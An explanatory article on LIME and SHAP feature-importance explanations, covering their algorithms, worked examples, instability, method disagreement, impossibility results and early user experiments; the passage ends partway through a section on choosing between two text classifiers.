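# Do Feature-Importance Explanations Such as LIME Help People Decide More Accurately?

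## What are feature-importance explanations, and how do they decide what a person sees?

A feature-importance explanation gives each input of a machine-learning model a number showing how much it raised or lowered one prediction. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are the best-known methods for computing these numbers. Software designers use them to choose what a person sees beside the prediction, such as which words of a document to colour or which entries in a medical file or loan application to put at the top. Designers hope that people who can see which inputs influenced a prediction will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

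In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) showed explanations of this kind to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. A worker reads a review of a Chicago hotel and decides whether it was written by a real guest or by someone researchers paid to invent it. One review complains that the Talbott Hotel's staff make guests feel unwelcome, that room service takes over an hour, and that the bathroom towels are the best thing about the place. The model's prediction, genuine or deceptive, appears above the text. Ten words in the review are highlighted in blue, with darker shades for words that weigh more in the model's calculation. The worker may ignore the prediction and highlighting, and earns a bonus for a right answer.

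Each word here is a *feature*, an input the model uses. In a loan model, the features might be income, age and existing debt. A feature's number is its *importance score*, which many papers call an attribution. Lai and Tan could take the scores directly from their model because it was linear, meaning it has a fixed weight for every word and adds up the weights of the words in the review. They coloured the ten words with the largest weights, ignoring the sign, so a worker could see that a word mattered but not which way it counted.

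Few modern models are that simple. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) distinguish models that are interpretable by design from *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training, often for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. LIME and SHAP are both post-hoc. They are also local, meaning that each set of scores applies to a single prediction, so the same word can score high in one review and near zero in the next.

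Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method perturbs one case (for a text, by deleting words at random), records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights are the importance scores. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works on any classifier. In their example of a model that predicts flu, the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can then use medical knowledge to judge whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction.

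SHAP, proposed by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Suppose a model puts the average loan applicant's risk of default at 20% and one applicant's at 50%, using income and existing debt. If income is revealed first, the prediction rises from 20% to 30%, and debt then raises it to 50%. In the opposite order, debt raises the prediction from 20% to 44%, and income adds the last 6 points. Income's score is the average of 10 and 6, which is 8 points, and debt's is the average of 20 and 24, which is 22. Together they account for the 30 points between the average applicant and this one. Real models have far more features and possible orders, so software usually estimates the averages. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points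 out that several different scores are called Shapley values, because the features not yet revealed can be treated in more than one way.

Because a separate procedure produces these scores, they can misdescribe the model. *Faithfulness* is the usual term for how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. An explanation can be perfectly faithful even when the model's reasons are bad.

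### What designers use the scores to choose

Importance scores are most often used to pick the features that a person sees, or sees first. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can follow a prediction through hundreds of weighted features, so LIME has a setting, K, for the maximum number of words in an explanation. They suggest that K could grow as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant. Lai and Tan chose ten words, and a follow-up on the same hotel reviews, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), also highlighted ten. That number is a guess about how many words readers can handle, since nothing about hotel reviews makes ten the right choice.

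Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study this selection as a problem in its own right. A *highlighting policy* is a rule that picks a few features to show in each case, such as lines of an applicant's CV for a hiring manager, parts of a medical file for a doctor, or aspects of a candidate's background for an admissions committee. The policy can pick different features for different applicants or patients, unlike a form that always shows the same fields. In their model the decision maker sees only what the policy picks, whereas the Mechanical Turk worker could still read the whole review. A poor selection presumably does more harm in their model, because the decision maker cannot look up what the policy left out.

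Scores can also help determine which cases a person sees. Someone deciding whether to put a model into service cannot inspect thousands of predictions, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure, SP-LIME, that picks a small set of representative cases whose explanations do not repeat one another. They mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look accurate in testing but fail in use, and explanations of a few predictions would expose the problem by listing the ID number among the reasons. Evidence that explanations help people judge a model is weak evidence that they help with a decision about one case, such as the one facing the worker with the hotel review.

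Designers also decide whether to show an explanation at all, and they usually show one every time by default. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead tested supporting explanations that appear only when the user's trust in the model is low. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, study the same choice for any kind of support information, including a model's prediction. They propose showing it only where it is expected to reduce the person's errors, and they call the expected reduction the *value of information*. Estimating this value requires data on how often people err on similar cases with and without the information, which importance scores don't provide.

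### Three things that "important" can mean

A high importance score means that a feature strongly influenced the model's output. People who see a highlighted word or a fact at the top of a list can easily assume that the feature is also informative about the truth, or useful to them given what they already know. LIME and SHAP measure only the influence on the output, and in ordinary cases a feature can have one of these three properties without the others.

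A model may need a patient's age to predict a disease that is unrelated to age. If the disease is related to blood pressure, a good model corrects for the fact that normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading is more alarming in a patient of 30 than in one of 80. Statisticians call a feature used this way a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and report proofs that LIME and SHAP both assign importance to suppressors. They consider this a basic defect, because a doctor who sees "age" highlighted may take the patient's age as a sign of illness. That seems right for a reader who treats each highlighted feature as separate evidence. A doctor who sees the patient's age and blood pressure and knows how they interact can make the same correction as the model, but a list of separate scores doesn't show that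 the model uses age for this correction.

A feature can also be informative about the truth and receive no score, because the model relies on a close substitute. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast two users. A refused loan applicant cares only about the features the bank's model used. A cancer researcher wants to know which genes govern the response to a drug and cares little about the particular model. If several genes rise and fall together and the model uses only one, scores that are true to the model are zero for the others, and the researcher may drop the gene that matters. One variant of SHAP suits the researcher better because it spreads credit across correlated features. But even this variant divides up the model's prediction, so when the model wrongly classifies a genuine review as deceptive, every version of the score explains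 the wrong classification.

A feature can influence the model and be informative about the right answer without being useful to the person. For example, the word "Chicago" predicts that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) trained classifiers on the same 1,600 reviews and kept only the words that were predictive in all ten rounds of training, 16 for genuine reviews and 14 for deceptive ones. According to the paper, most lay readers would probably wonder why such words are predictive. A reader who sees "Chicago" in dark blue can't judge how much weight to give it except by trusting the model.

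The opposite problem arises when the person has already taken the feature into account. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people to guess house prices and then revise their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers disguised the names and values of two of the six features so that people could learn little from them on their own. They scored each feature in two ways. Ordinary SHAP measured its effect on the predicted price, and a variant called ILIV-SHAP measured how much information it added to what people's own guesses already contained. For one house, the lack of a fireplace had the largest effect on the prediction, minus $13,300. But the list shown to people put a disguised feature first, though its effect was less than half as large, minus $6,200, because the list was ordered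 by the ILIV-SHAP score. To compute that score, the researchers first had to collect guesses from people working without the model, which neither LIME nor ordinary SHAP uses.

### How to tell whether an explanation helped

An experiment on this question needs to measure how well people decide alone, how well the model does alone, how well people decide when they see the model's prediction, and how well they decide when they see both the prediction and the explanation. The third measurement, called the *advice-only baseline*, matters most. Without it, if people who see a prediction and highlighted words do better than people who see neither, the prediction may explain the whole improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) therefore defines the practical value of an explanation as the causal effect of providing it to people who already have the features and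 the prediction. Lai and Tan included an advice-only baseline, and they also ran a condition in which the interface coloured random words, to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of seeing any highlighting.

Researchers can assign different people to each condition, as Lai and Tan did, or have the same people complete each condition in turn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used three stages: participants decided alone, then saw the prediction, then saw the explanation. The change between the last two stages isolates what the explanation added, but people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it from the start.

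*Accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. *Agreement* is the share that match the model's prediction. Lai and Tan call this "trust", though it measures behavior rather than feelings. *Overreliance* means following the prediction when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Complementarity* means the person and the model together decide better than either does alone.

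How often people agree with a model does not measure how accurate they are. In an invented example, the model judges 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and people working alone would get 60 right.

| Out of 100 reviews | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person follows it | 60 | 70 |
| Model right, person rejects it (underreliance) | 20 | 10 |
| Model wrong, person follows it (overreliance) | 5 | 15 |
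| Model wrong, person rejects it | 15 | 5 |
| **Agreement with the model** | **65** | **85** |
| **Correct decisions** | **75** | **75** |

The explanation leads people to accept ten more correct predictions and ten more incorrect ones, so agreement rises by 20 points and accuracy doesn't change. Underreliance falls from 25% to 12.5% of the cases where the model is right, and overreliance rises from 25% to 75% of the cases where it is wrong. Without the advice-only column, a researcher would see accuracy rise from 60 to 75 and might credit the explanation with a gain that came entirely from the prediction. If accepting a wrong prediction is worse than rejecting a right one, the explanation in this example does harm even though accuracy stays the same.

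People who follow a model equally often can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a model that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They decide every case correctly if the predictions they reject are exactly the wrong ones, but only a third of cases if they reject only correct predictions.

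Accuracy can also be misleading, because when a model is more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy merely by making them follow the model more often. In the table, a person who followed every prediction without reading any reviews would make 80 correct decisions, more than either group, with overreliance at 100%. Complementarity is a stricter test, which here would require more than 80 correct decisions. People can reach that only by rejecting more wrong predictions than right ones.

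Counts of final decisions also don't show why a person agreed with the model. Some of the 15 people who followed a wrong verdict may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about whether to count such cases as overreliance. The older convention counts any wrong decision that matches wrong advice, while a newer one counts it only if the person started with the right answer and gave it up. The newer convention requires collecting a first answer before the advice appears, which 20 of the 22 experiments did. Even then, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, researchers can't infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice.

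## How does LIME rank features, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

LIME ranks features by their weights in the linear model that it fits to altered copies of a case. The designer must make several choices that have nothing to do with the model being explained, or accept the software's defaults, and these choices can change which features rank highest.

### The algorithm

For a hotel review, the procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues designed has six steps.

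1. Split the review into components that are either on or off, in this case its words. In a photograph the components are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In a table of numbers, the software by default cuts each feature's range into four bins, and a component is on when a value lies in the same bin as the original.
2. Make several thousand copies of the review and delete random words from each.
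3. Run the model on every copy and record the output, such as the probability that the review is deceptive.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original.
5. Select K words with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression to those K words alone. Its coefficients are the importance scores, and sorting them by size gives the ranking.

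With 5,000 copies, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

The components LIME ranks need not be the model's own inputs. If a model converts words into long strings of numbers that nobody could read, LIME will still produce a list of words. But the components can't explain some predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model responds to the colour of the whole picture, so no list of superpixels can explain the label.

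In symbols, *f* is the model, *x* the original case, *z* an altered copy and *z′* the copy's list of ons and offs. LIME chooses the linear formula *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The first term, L, adds up the squared gaps between the model's output and the formula's output over all the copies, so a small L means a good local fit. The weight π(z) comes from an exponential kernel:

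π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the *kernel width*. When σ is small, only near-identical copies count, but as it grows, distant copies come to count almost as much as close ones.

The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. In LIME's usual form, it is zero if the formula uses K features or fewer and infinite if it uses more, so the list can have at most K features. A word that would have ranked K + 1 gets no score, even if it mattered almost as much as the word ranked K. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME uses Lasso to approximate them.

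### A worked example: "not good"

Suppose a review contains the words "not" and "good", and a model scores how positive it is. The full review scores 0.1. It scores 0.3 with "good" deleted, 0.9 with "not" deleted, and 0.5 with both deleted.

Adding "good" raises the score by 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.9) when "not" is absent, but lowers it by 0.2 (from 0.3 to 0.1) when "not" is present. LIME's linear formula has only one number for "good", so LIME has to average the two effects, with weights set by the kernel.

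If all four versions have equal weight, "good" gets (−0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = +0.1. If each deleted word halves a version's weight, the versions with "not" count twice as much as those without it, and "good" gets (2 × −0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0. If each deletion cuts the weight to a quarter, "good" gets (4 × −0.2 + 0.4) / 5 = −0.08. When D² is the number of deleted words, these three cases correspond to an unlimited kernel width and widths of about 1.20 and about 0.85.

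| Weight left after each deletion | Kernel width | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Formula's output for the full review (model: 0.1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Unlimited | −0.50 | +0.10 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Half | 1.20 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| A quarter | 0.85 | −0.68 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.89 |

R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the formula accounts for. It rises as the kernel narrows, because the fit then gives more weight to versions close to the real review. The formula becomes less accurate for versions further away. At the narrowest width in the table, it gives 0.88 for the version with neither word, which the model scores at 0.5.

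"Not" comes first at every width, so the ranking of these two words can be trusted, but the sign of "good" changes with the width. An interface that colours positive words green and negative words red would show "good" in green at one setting and red at another, with the same model and the same review. In a longer review, with the explanation limited to ten words, a score near zero would also push "good" off the list. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a model can be too irregular, even close to the case being explained, for any linear formula to describe it faithfully. They suggested showing users an estimate of the fit.

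### What is proved about LIME's scores

If the model itself is linear, LIME should recover its weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that this is roughly true for tables of numbers, assuming samples from a normal distribution and no extra penalty in the regression. Each feature's score is then, on average, proportional to the model's true sensitivity to that feature. Features the model ignores get scores close to zero, and the random error shrinks as the number of samples grows.

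However, the constant of proportionality differs from one feature to the next, which can distort the ranking. Garreau and von Luxburg give the example of a model that computes 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second and ignores eight others. Both features have the same influence, but LIME's theoretical scores for the case they chose are 11.4 and −4.1, so the first looks almost three times as important. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's score fell to zero. They also proved that the formula generally has some error even at the case it is meant to explain. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

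Their second analysis, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers LIME's default settings and more kinds of model. LIME again ignores features that a linear model doesn't use. For models that divide the data into regions and give each region its own prediction, as decision trees do, the paper proves that LIME produces artifacts that can mislead. Models built from decision trees are commonly used on tabular data such as loan applications and medical records. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the scores when the number of samples is large, and shows that the scores are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. These proofs show that LIME's scores have some connection with the model, but the firmest guarantees are for simple models, which have the least need for LIME.

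### Variation between runs

LIME picks its samples at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different lists of top features. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on an image network's predictions for 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each. They compared the top 20 superpixels from different runs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items on both. At LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, the index stayed at about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, which means two runs shared only about 11 of their 20 superpixels.

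Tan and colleagues found that LIME's kernel, which gives little weight to distant samples, was a main cause of its sensitivity to sampling noise. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the kernel to protect against that noise. At a width of 0.25, switching off a single superpixel cuts a sample's weight to about a ten-millionth. An image with 20 superpixels has about a million on/off combinations, and only 21 of them have at most one superpixel off, so a few thousand random samples will usually include none of these. Nearly every sample then has a negligible weight. LIME's software also adds a ridge penalty, which pulls all the scores towards zero. With so little weight on the data, the penalty dominates the fit, so the scores are tiny and their order depends heavily on chance.

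*Inpainting Insights* (2026) found steadier rankings. It also ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, and reports an agreement of 0.889 on Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). But it calculated agreement only for the ten superpixels with the largest average scores. This leaves out changes in which superpixels take the last places on the list, where small errors matter most, and probably explains part of the difference from Tan and colleagues' result.

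In tables with few features, feature scores can change noticeably while their order stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also relies on sampling, to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people from 12 features, including age and occupation. LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP's, although the two methods had different computing budgets. Patel then replaced exact ages with broad age bands. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its random variation under all six banding schemes, but the order of the features hardly changed. Rerunning LIME changed its feature order more than the age bands did.

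*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) excluded LIME and SHAP from its main analysis because both were highly unstable on a neural network. Their average robustness scores were below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability.

### Sensitivity to the kernel width

More samples reduce the variation between runs, but they don't help with the "not good" problem. That calculation already used every possible version of the review, and the sign still depended on the width.

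Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) showed in *OptiLIME* that the choice of kernel width is a trade-off. When they ran LIME at many widths on a model whose output follows a wavy curve, repeated runs agreed better as the width grew, but the fit got worse. A narrow kernel allows a good linear fit because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, but the slope of a line is hard to estimate from points bunched closely together. Garreau and von Luxburg explain that a very wide kernel makes LIME describe the whole model with one formula, while a very narrow one leaves it with nothing to compare.

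No general rule exists for choosing the right kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg called finding one an open problem in 2020, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists kernel tuning and instability among LIME's difficulties.

### Samples that could not exist

Standard LIME alters features independently of one another. In real data, height is correlated with weight, and age with years of employment, so many of LIME's samples describe people who could not exist. If the software treats every occupation as a separate yes-or-no feature, as Patel points out, LIME will generate people with two occupations or none. The model was not trained on such people, but its outputs for them still affect the scores. Images have a similar problem because LIME has to fill in missing superpixels. Tan and colleagues note that if the replacement is black, important black pixels may not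 be highlighted.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measured the effect on the census data that Patel used, comparing LIME's sampling with several alternatives for 250 predictions. One alternative, joint sampling, keeps the features together as they occur in the data. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples as unusual, versus 4.2% of jointly drawn samples and 10.1% of real people it had not seen before. Switching from joint sampling to LIME's sampling changed the top-ranked feature in 90% of evaluations.

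Broken correlations may be only a small part of that effect. Shuffling every feature's values should also break the correlations, but the detector flagged only 4.8% of the shuffled samples, and their scores moved about a quarter as far from the joint scores as LIME's did. LIME's samples also differ from the data in scale, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. Whatever the cause, the choice of samples determined which feature ranked highest in nine cases out of ten, and people usually look at that feature first.

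Checking the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommended, gives only limited protection against unreliable rankings. In the shuffling experiments, the scores changed, but the formula's accuracy in predicting the model's outputs on new samples did not change comparably. Patel likewise found that LIME's R² stayed nearly constant while its scores changed. Evidently, several rankings can fit the same model about equally well.

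### Disagreement between LIME and SHAP

A designer who checks LIME's list against SHAP's may find that they disagree even though both are calculated correctly. In the "not good" example, SHAP adds the words one at a time, in both orders. Adding "good" first raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding it second lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1, so its average effect is +0.1. LIME with a kernel width of 0.85 gives −0.08. The results differ because SHAP weights the two orders equally, whereas LIME with a narrow kernel mostly describes reviews that still contain "not".

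Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, investigated how often explanation methods disagree and what people do about it. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. 22 of them almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Almost all said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. They cared about which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign, and typically looked at the top five to ten.

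The researchers turned these concerns into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share of the top k that both methods also put in the same position. The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use a network's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each input). They used enough samples for the scores to settle, so random variation between runs does not explain their results.

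The methods agreed poorly on text, which is the relevant case for someone highlighting words in a hotel review. For the top 11 words in news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods disagreed less on tables, though more on a credit dataset with 20 features than on a dataset about criminal defendants with seven. The researchers suspect that disagreement grows with the number of features. Some of the agreement on tables with few features is also automatic, since any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, shared 95% of their top superpixels and put 85% in the same position. The gradient methods, which scored single pixels, disagreed strongly with one another, and for one pair the correlation between the two rankings was almost exactly zero.

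Krishna and colleagues also gave 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP two-thirds of the time. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent, and that one explanation matched the participant's intuition. Choosing by intuition defeats much of the purpose of an explanation, which is most valuable when the model does something its user doesn't expect. Among the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two proposed using a measure such as fidelity.

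*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. The designer would then not have to choose between methods, but the explanations could agree and still misrepresent the model. Researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations both hide what drives the predictions.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about methods that are both complete and linear. It doesn't show that all importance scores are worthless, though people sometimes read it that way. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. It is *linear* if, when the model is a plain sum of separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were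 the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The theorems don't cover LIME.

The theorem concerns what a person can infer from a score about the model's behaviour near the case. Suppose SHAP reports that an applicant's income added 8 points to the predicted risk of default, and the applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would lower the risk. Two flexible models could give the same score, even though a small raise would lower the predicted risk in one and increase it in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any score and any two kinds of local behaviour. The score compares the applicant with a whole population, so it depends on how the model treats incomes far from the applicant's. Changing the model's behaviour at those distant incomes can produce any score without altering its behaviour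 nearby.

Their theorem concerns tests that use only the scores to decide between two hypotheses, such as "risk rises with income here" and "risk falls". A test's *sensitivity* is its chance of accepting the second hypothesis when it is true, and its *specificity* is its chance of keeping the first when that is true. Both are measured for the model on which the test does worst, among those that fit the hypothesis. Specificity can never exceed 1 − sensitivity, a limit that a coin toss also reaches. The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its present value, that the comparison population includes cases further away, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain certain functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP describes linear models correctly.

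A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well SHAP works on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the model's output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Without detailed knowledge of the model and data, they found no way to tell in advance whether a method would work.

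They recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then testing the model directly. To find out whether a slightly higher income would help, one can raise the income and rerun the model. This takes many more runs when many features may change together. In their example with ten features, a reliable check for sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features. In the "not good" example, the score starts at 0.5, "not" contributes −0.2, "good" contributes +0.4, and the pair together contributes a further −0.6. These numbers reproduce all four of the model's outputs exactly, without a kernel width.

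### Repaired versions of LIME

GLIME and OptiLIME propose fixes as well as identifying problems. LIME samples widely and then gives most samples almost no weight. One version of GLIME instead draws samples in proportion to the weights LIME would have given them. Tan and colleagues proved that this version converges on the same scores as LIME, and in their image experiments it needed only 200 to 400 samples to give stable explanations. This removes the sampling noise but not the dependence on kernel width, so the score for "good" would still change sign at a width of 1.20.

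A second version, GLIME-Gauss, makes small random changes to the original case, so it doesn't need to replace missing parts. It fitted the image network better than standard LIME did. Bilodeau and colleagues sampled in much the same way for their "LIME" condition, so their more favourable results for LIME may not apply to the standard software. In one trial, ten people rated how well explanations helped them understand a network's mistakes, and gave GLIME 3.42 out of 5 and LIME 2.33. These ratings don't show whether the explanations would help anyone decide more accurately.

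OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that still achieves a fit set by the designer, because wider kernels give more stable explanations. Visani and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years from 79 clinical measurements, with a required fit (R²) of 0.9. The explanation for a 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel than the one for a 65-year-old, and was less stable. Each search took about two minutes. OptiLIME replaces an obscure setting with one that a designer can understand, but somebody still has to choose it, and the choice can change the sign of a feature's score. For "not good", the score for "good" would be positive with a required R² of 0.8 and negative with 0.9.

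Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, surveyed dozens of other variants and sorted them by the fault each one addresses. These are some of them:

| Variant | What it changes | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs | Variation between runs |
| DLIME | Uses similar real cases from the training data in place of random samples | Variation between runs |
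| BayLIME | Can combine the samples with prior knowledge about the features | Variation between runs, poor fit |
| GMM-LIME | Draws samples from an estimate of how the data are distributed | Variation between runs, poor fit |
| QLIME | Fits a curved formula instead of a straight one | Explanations that are not local enough |
| LIMEtree | Fits decision trees instead of a linear formula | Poor fit |
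| Anchors | Produces rules instead of scores | Explanations that are hard to read |

Most of these improvements have drawbacks. S-LIME takes much more computing time, according to Tan and colleagues, and Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may describe the model badly where training data are sparse. Replacing the linear formula addresses the cause of the "not good" problem, and Anchors can produce the rule that "not good" signals a negative review. But a rule or a tree doesn't assign one number to each word, so it doesn't give designers a ranking for choosing which words to highlight.

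*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its method, HF-LIME, is more accurate and more stable than LIME. Its evidence for stability is that the error of the fit varies less, but this does not show that the same features rank highest each time. Knab and colleagues found that about half of the LIME variants they surveyed had no public code, and that researchers often compared their own variant only with the original LIME. Many methods beat LIME on some measure, but a designer cannot tell from this literature which one to use.

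## What did the first LIME experiments test?

The first LIME experiments, which Ribeiro and colleagues published with the method in 2016, tested whether people could pick the better of two models, repair a bad one, and work out what a model relied on. Later researchers tested whether LIME helps people predict a model's output. None of these experiments measured whether people decided individual cases more accurately.

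### How SP-LIME picks cases

SP-LIME, where SP stands for submodular pick, chooses its small set of representative cases in four steps.

1. Run LIME on every case and put the scores in a matrix W, with one row per case and one column per feature. Drop the signs, so that W(i, j) is the size of feature j's score in case i.
2. Give each feature a global importance, I(j) = √(Σ W(i, j)), adding up its scores over all cases. Because of the square root, a word with four times the total score counts only twice as much.
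3. Define the *coverage* of a set of cases as the sum of I(j) over all features that have a nonzero score in at least one of them. A feature counts once, however many of the chosen cases contain it.
4. Starting from an empty set, add the case that raises coverage most. Repeat until the set holds B cases, the number of explanations a person is willing to read.

In this invented example, LIME has explained four hotel reviews and the reader has time for two.

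| | "Chicago" | "luxury" | "bathroom" | "location" | "price" | Coverage alone | Coverage added after Review 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.7 | |
| Review 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Review 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Review 4 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Total score | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | | |
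| Global importance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | | |

SP-LIME picks Review 1 first because its three words add 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7 to the coverage. Review 2 has the highest scores, but it now adds nothing because Review 1 already covers both of its words. SP-LIME then picks Review 3, which adds 0.5 for "bathroom", over Review 4, which would add only 0.4 for "location". The two chosen reviews have a total coverage of 2.2.

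Reviews 3 and 4 would have been a better choice, since together they cover all five words and reach 2.6. The greedy procedure misses this pair because it never replaces its first choice. Checking every combination is impractical on real data, as there are about 26 billion billion ways to choose ten cases from 400. But coverage is *submodular*, meaning that a case never adds more to a large set than it would add to a smaller set inside it. The greedy procedure therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. In the example it reaches 85%.

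The guarantee applies only to coverage as SP-LIME calculates it. Review 1 counts as covering "price" even though the word's score there is only 0.05, which a reader could easily overlook. SP-LIME also ignores whether a score is positive or negative, so a word that points to "genuine" in one review and "deceptive" in another counts as covered once either review is picked. It inherits any errors in LIME's scores, and as Madsen and colleagues note, it takes a lot of computation because it needs a LIME explanation for every case. At three seconds each, 1,000 reviews take 50 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues left photographs for future work, since a superpixel in one picture has no counterpart in the next.

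Others have since used the procedure to teach people a task. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) used it to choose ten practice reviews for people who then judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Most of the explanation methods in that experiment came with different practice reviews, so it is harder to tell whether a difference in scores came from the explanations or the practice.

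### Simulated users

Before recruiting anyone, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simulated users. They labelled a random quarter of the words in a set of product reviews "untrustworthy", and called a prediction trustworthy if deleting those words left it unchanged. The simulated user was given the list of untrustworthy words and LIME's linear formula, but not the model, and had to judge whether each prediction was trustworthy. It scored between 91.8 and 96.7 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. When the explanation was ten random words instead, F1 was about 15.

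This is good evidence that LIME's formula tracked these models' behavior. It is weaker evidence about how people would use LIME, since they may not know which words to distrust and may misread the scores. A prediction could also meet this definition of trustworthy and still be wrong, because the definition covers only the words the prediction depends on.

### Choosing between two classifiers

The first experiment with people used two classifiers that sort posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The original classifier had learned coincidental patterns in its training data. For example, the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers removed many such features before training the second classifier. They then tested both classifiers on 1,638 web pages about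 religion and atheism.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

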